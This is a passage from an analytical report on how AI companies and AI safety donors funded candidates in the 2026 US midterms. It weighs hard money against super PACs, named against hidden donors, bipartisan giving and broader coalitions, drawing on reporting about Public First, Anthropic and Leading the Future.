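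Anthropic's connection to Public First didn't hurt the Democrats the group backed, as it should have if voters disliked all AI companies equally. One possible reason is that nobody was well placed to attack them over it. A Republican who attacked Rutinel over Anthropic would have invited questions about the AI investors who gave to Trump and the technology companies that paid for his ballroom. Democrats attacking each other in a primary don't have that problem. Nida Allam had criticized Foushee over Anthropic's money in March, and Lasher rebuked both AI companies in June, as Rogelberg reported. So Public First's good record with Democrats in November doesn't mean that its support won't hurt candidates in the next round of primaries.

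### Signs that the industry's money had become a burden

Politicians and donors changed their behavior before the election, which is better evidence that the money was a burden than the results are. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

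Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. Some of the networks' choices have a more ordinary explanation. Primaries are cheaper to influence, and backing certain winners earns goodwill and lets a network report a high success rate. Fairshake does the same. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of 18 competitive races, and it told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners 92 percent of the time. But a network that had planned to frighten legislators, and still had $20 million at the end, would normally be expected to have spent more in the closest races.

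Greg Brockman's decision is harder to explain as strategy. He and his wife, Anna, had given Leading the Future $25 million. In September he withdrew a second $25 million after pressure from technology workers, Curi reports. The pressure came from people whom AI companies need to hire and keep, so it is weak evidence of what voters thought. But it does show that political spending can hurt a donor even when it hurts no candidate. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

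Guardrails wants AI money to remain a political liability. "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," the group said after the election. According to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), its sister organization, Guardrails Action, had warned politicians in a letter a month earlier that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

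Candidates don't yet have firm evidence that the threat works at the polls. Campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post before the election that messages attacking data centers were performing poorly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in difficult races may also have used the message more often, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

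A campaign to make AI money a political liability could also hurt AI safety donors. Guardrails has so far chosen targets with ties to the industry, and its aims overlap with Public First's. But voters who learn to distrust AI money may not distinguish between an AI company that opposes regulation and one that asks for it, just as Allam did not in her attacks on Foushee.

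## The choices open to AI safety donors and what stigma costs each

AI safety donors can't stop opponents from asking who is paying, but their choices about how to give and whom to support affect how much damage the answer does. The methods that attract the least criticism usually move less money or give other people more control over it.

Much of the reporting on this money comes from Transformer, a publication about AI policy whose main donor is Coefficient Giving. Transformer has disclosed this and has sharply criticized Public First, but it is not a neutral judge of which methods work best.

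### Hard money or super PACs

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which used FEC records. The average donor gave more than $12,500, so only about 70 people gave. Three of them supplied roughly a third of the total. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. OpenAI employees gave just over $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on AI safety.

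A campaign can spend direct donations on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies, and it controls the message. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs and now runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that an outside group's mistake can backfire on a candidate who can't prevent it. Flynn had this problem with the ads calling Salinas a drug lobbyist, and Bores may have had it with the fake accounts promoting him.

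*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide for donors, estimates that a dollar given to a candidate does more than five times as much good as a dollar given to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4). If the ratio is five, the $186,000 that Anthropic employees gave Bores was worth about $930,000 in super PAC money. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million on him, about 16 times that amount. To replace that spending with one-fifth as much in direct donations, Bores would have needed almost 860 more people to give the $3,500 maximum for the primary. AI safety donors use super PACs mainly because there aren't yet enough of them to do this.

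Hard money draws less attention than television ads, but opponents can still find it. Campaigns report their donors' employers and cities, which is how reporters learned that donors in Berkeley had given Bores more than donors in Manhattan had. In October, Beale (2026) reported on a much smaller sum in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, an article for a conservative news site. Beale noted that state lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules at the time.

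A commenter on the donors' guide was more pessimistic, saying the donors would look like a bloc if a major news outlet noticed the same few hundred names on the donor lists of candidates with similar views on AI. The commenter thought people in Washington already saw them as one, "arguably in a bad way".

Anthropic's committee makes the connection even easier to spot. In April 2026 the company formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC that, unlike a super PAC, can give money to candidates. Employees may contribute up to $5,000 a year each, and the committee plans to support both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By late May it had raised $119,019 but had not yet chosen any candidates. Many large corporations have such committees, so politicians are used to them. But a gift from AnthroPAC appears in a candidate's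 filings under the company's name, so a rival doesn't have to look up where donors work.

Steinhauser advises campaigns to cover their budgets with hard money first and treat super PAC support as a supplement. The 2022 and 2026 primaries support this advice. Opponents criticized Flynn and Bores for raising hard money far from their districts, but they attacked the super PACs much more often.

### Named or hidden donors

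The Public First network has a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, and three super PACs, which do. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, passes most of its donations to the other two.

The figures below cover money raised by September 30, 2026, and come from three pages of Transformer's campaign finance tracker: *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. The listed donors account for all but about $1 million of what Jobs and Democracy raised.

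| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.24 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None | $3.91 million |

Leaving out transfers between the super PACs, the nonprofit supplied $24.3 million of the $29.7 million they raised, or more than four-fifths.

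Many people assumed this was Anthropic's money. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, it described the policies it wanted and did not mention any restriction on using the money in elections. News outlets, including Transformer, reported that the gift would pay for campaign ads. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether it complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson answered that the company had forbidden using its gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

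Anthropic was more open about its second gift. On July 21, it announced another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence a federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's condition raised the question of who had paid for the ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* answered it by elimination:

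1. The April filings showed that Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million.
2. Super PACs exist to influence elections, so the nonprofit could not have used Anthropic's gift for this.
3. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor.
4. At least $5.5 million must therefore have come from donors whom the public could not identify.

The reasoning holds if the nonprofit obeyed Anthropic's condition, and by September the same reasoning applied to the full $24.3 million. It doesn't show how many people gave the money or that they wanted to stay anonymous, although Transformer wrote that they had declined to reveal themselves. The nonprofit won't discuss its donors, which the law allows.

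Even with the condition, Anthropic's $40 million can affect elections. It can pay for salaries, polling and issue ads, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns. The usual limit on campaign spending under the tax rules is half of a nonprofit's total spending, so each dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost another dollar on campaigns.

Even education and campaigning can be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an ad in which it said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. The ad may not count as political activity under the tax rules, because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

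When Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, Axios reported, so at least three-quarters had come from elsewhere. Critics of the network sometimes overstate the company's share. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of Molly White's tracker, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. However, Anthropic's chief executive and employees did give about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million that the super PACs received from named individuals.

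Transformer thinks the early confusion helped Public First, because politicians believed that a very rich company would defend them. But the impression also hurt the candidates. In March, Nida Allam attacked Foushee over Anthropic's money, a month before outsiders knew that the company's gift could not have paid for any campaign ads for Foushee. If Public First had explained this restriction earlier, Foushee would at least have had an answer, although it would have led to questions about who was really paying.

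The secrecy also makes it easy for opponents to accuse Public First Action of hypocrisy, because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. Keeping donors secret while supporting rules that make companies reveal dangers in their models isn't strictly a contradiction, since the two kinds of disclosure serve different purposes, but that is hard to explain in a 30-second ad. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

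Leading the Future did better on this point because its super PACs named their donors. But in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the watchdog Campaign Legal Center accuses two of them of paying shell companies to hide how they spend their money. The FEC had no quorum to rule on the complaint.

A hidden donation does the most damage when the donor's name comes out later, as it did in Oregon. A donor named from the start will still face attacks, but the candidate can answer them before people vote.

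### A movement insider or an established politician

Donors don't have to persuade a candidate from their own movement, such as Flynn, who will probably put unusual effort into one issue. But rivals can say the candidate answers to the donors, and someone new to politics has no record to disprove it.

AI safety donors may need insiders less than pandemic donors did. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Daniel Eth argues that most politicians probably already lean toward regulating AI, as most voters do, but are wary of powerful companies. If he is right, they mainly need protection from the industry's ads, and donors can offer that to established politicians.

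Eth's argument applies better to winning votes for a bill than to getting one written. Many legislators may agree with a policy without making it a priority, which was Snyder-Beattie's complaint about the pandemic plan. But Bores and Wiener had both written AI safety bills as state legislators before donors backed them for Congress. Donors who want someone to write the next bill can find candidates in state legislatures as well as in their own movement.

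Public First Action also looks for allies with a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), it covers AI transparency, children, workers, national security, protection for whistleblowers, and how the federal government and the states should divide responsibility. This brings in politicians who would never have met an effective altruist. But a sponsored bill or a difficult vote is better evidence of their views, because candidates who want a super PAC's help can easily give the right answers.

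Established candidates have done better than Flynn, but they usually do better regardless of who funds them. Their main rivals may also favor regulation. In Manhattan, donors spent $15 million supporting Bores against Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, Stan notes, and they may now need Lasher's vote. Donors should therefore compare their candidate with the likely alternative before spending on a primary.

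### Both parties or one

A federal AI law in the next two years will almost certainly need Republican support, because Trump can veto Democrats' bills until January 2029 and Senate Republicans can filibuster most of them. Some donors may still be tempted to work only with Democrats after the November elections. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over AI data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

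Republican allies also matter in the longer term. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians will have a reason to oppose it even when their own voters want regulation. Eth points out that polls find support for regulation in both parties. Axios reports that Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who helped found Public First Action, argues that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China are not partisan goals.

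The network has spent heavily on this idea. Defending Our Values spent $7.88 million on races involving Republicans, including $1.49 million to support Carlos De La Cruz and nearly $1 million for Celeste Maloy. Jobs and Democracy spent $18.49 million, but $15.03 million of that went to Bores in the Manhattan primary. It spent $3.46 million on all its other races combined, less than half of what Defending Our Values spent. The Manhattan primary makes the network look more Democratic than the rest of its spending was.

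The first $7 million or so of ads in Public First Action's $15 million conservative project featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

Critics object to the candidates the network supports in both parties. The newsletter One Thousand Means complained in a comment under Transformer's article that Public First Action was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also said the network was alienating the left by entering bitter Democratic primaries.

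The nonprofit's first ad lends some support to the complaint about Republicans. It praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for a children's safety bill and for the TRUMP America AI Act, which Axios describes as an attempt to write into law the president's call for a national AI framework. The president made that call in an executive order targeting state AI laws. On the day the ad started, Anthropic wrote that it was funding a group that opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The two positions are compatible if the federal rules are strong enough, but a voter could reasonably wonder whether the ad was meant to reward a commitment to AI safety or to gain a political ally.

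The complaint about Democratic primaries fits the race between Foushee and Allam. *The anti-AIPAC PAC talks about its 2026 strategy* (Weigel, 2026) reports that the anti-AIPAC super PAC that supported Allam made its debut there with half a million dollars. Progressives already saw the race as a fight over Israel and outside money. By supporting Foushee, Public First took a side in that fight whether it wanted to or not, and turned a candidate who was also suspicious of the AI industry into an opponent.

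Donors who work with both parties can still be accused of partisanship or opportunism. The Bull Moose Project presented AI safety donors as Democrats. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, treats Brown's $250,000 gift to a Republican super PAC as part of Anthropic's effort to please the Trump administration. Shultz found that Brown's few earlier gifts to candidates did not go to Republicans, which made the change look tactical.

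Political donations may also hurt individual donors' careers. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* addresses technical experts who might someday want to help the government oversee AI. Its estimates are informed guesses by a technical person who consulted about seven people in policy.

The risk is greatest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees who run agencies or advise the president. Administrations choose them partly for loyalty, and hard money donations are easy to look up. The author heard that someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Most of the government's 2.4 million other civilian jobs are supposed to be nonpartisan, and rejecting applicants because of their donations is illegal. The author still guesses that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes these jobs about 20 percent harder to get under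 Trump.

Giving to both parties doesn't make a person neutral. By one estimate, someone who wants to change sides would need a convincing story and would have to give the new party about five times as much as they gave the old one. One solution is for each donor to choose a party. If 100 people each gave $7,000 to the best candidate in each party, both candidates would get $700,000. If half of them gave only to Democrats and half only to Republicans, each candidate would get $350,000, and the other $700,000 would go to the next-best choices. Both parties would still receive money, and each donor would remain eligible for jobs with one of them.

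The author doesn't think most technical people should stop donating, and found it hard to imagine the government needing more than 40 of them while also being very selective about politics. The guide's advice to be especially careful is therefore only for people who have an unusually good chance of working for a Republican administration or are already considering policy careers. If everyone who knows about AI safety stayed neutral, the politicians who support it would face the industry's super PACs without their help.

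Donors who worry about their careers can give through nonprofits, which don't have to name them. Protecting a career is a better reason for privacy than wanting to mislead voters, but the same anonymity exposes the candidate to complaints about dark money.

Companies can also seek influence in both parties without giving to candidates. In October Anthropic announced a "presidential engagement" effort to explain AI policy to serious contenders of both parties before 2028 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). The effort avoids campaign money, but opponents who accuse the company of writing its own rules could make the same charge about its advice.

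### Tech wealth or a broader base

Anthropic's critics attribute the 2026 spending war to corporate interests. Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups both companies under the name "Big AI" and counts more than $180 million in gifts from the industry's companies and leaders. It describes the gifts as an open effort to elect candidates who share the donors' policy preferences. That description fits Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC, but not Anthropic's own $40 million, because of the condition attached to it.

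Corporate rivalry can't explain all the donations. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, against the wishes of their company's president. These employees had no obvious financial reason to help a competitor, so their donations weaken the charge of rivalry. But they are still well-paid people at an AI company, so their donations don't make the donors look much more like the public.

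The super PACs in the Public First network have the same problem. People who work at AI companies gave about $3.7 million of the $4.3 million that named individuals contributed. A voter who read the donor list would find very few people in other occupations.

Unions could offer members who live in the district, which donors' money can't buy. The service employees' union did this for Salinas. A candidate with union support can also truthfully say that local people asked for AI rules.

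Guardrails Alliance is the clearest attempt to build this kind of base. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) reports that its money comes from parents, unions and technology workers. But it had only about $400,000 on hand at the end of June, Axios reported. Small donors would need time to match what Jobs and Democracy spent on Bores, since about 300,000 of them would have to give $50 each.

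A broader coalition would also want a say in the policies. Unions may care more about layoffs than about a catastrophe, and residents near a planned data center may want to stop it even if doing so makes no difference to safety. Guardrails' founders are Democratic organizers, and most of its targets in November were Republicans. Donors who joined such a group would gain local support but might lose some of the Republicans Public First has spent millions trying to win over.

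An easier way for donors to try to escape the movement's reputation is to stop calling themselves effective altruists. They can have honest reasons for this. Many people who worry about AI never belonged to the movement, and a group that includes them shouldn't have to adopt its name or its views on malaria nets and the far future. Changing the name may also help people get government jobs. According to the career guide, a public connection to effective altruism or AI safety might be a bigger obstacle than party affiliation under both Biden and Trump.

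Voters are less likely to notice if donors drop the "effective altruism" label. Flynn's rivals attacked cryptocurrency, and Allam attacked Big Tech. Neither criticism depended on the label, so dropping it would not have helped. Opponents who care about the movement can still find donors' connections to it through grants, old posts and employers. Vlasto and the White House memo both mentioned the movement, even though neither Public First nor Dario Amodei claims the label.

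A new name broadens support only if new people also supply money or volunteers and help decide what the group wants. Justice Unites Us had its own name and cause, but Protect Our Future funded its work in Oregon, so the new name did not broaden support. A union-branded AI group funded only by AI companies would invite the same story about its funding. If a reporter asks about effective altruism, donors who no longer use the name will do less damage by explaining their connection to the movement than by denying one.

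### The five choices compared

The table shows where each choice creates or reduces stigma. The entries on voters are the least certain, because nobody has measured how many votes any of these choices gained or lost.

| Choice | Voters | Local party figures and the press | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money or super PACs | Hard money is less visible, while each super PAC ad can remind voters of the donor | Reporters criticize distant hard money donors, but super PACs cause more anger | Hard money can hurt a donor's chances of a government job, and a super PAC can offend the eventual winner |
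| Named or hidden donors | Few voters learn the names in time, but "dark money" is an easy attack | Naming donors early prevents a damaging discovery later | Hidden giving protects a donor's career but weakens a group's case for transparency |
| Insider or established politician | An established politician has a record to set against the donors | Insiders lack local allies and look imposed on the district | Experienced legislators have allies, but their rivals may also favor regulation |
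| Both parties or one | Little sign of an effect in November, when party decided most races | Giving to both draws complaints of opportunism, and giving to one draws complaints of partisanship | A group needs allies in both parties, but a donor who wants an appointment does better with one |
| Tech wealth or a broader base | Voters distrust AI companies, and some may not care which side a company is on | Unions bring local members, but a front group would make the story worse | Unions may help with Democrats and make it harder to work with Republicans |
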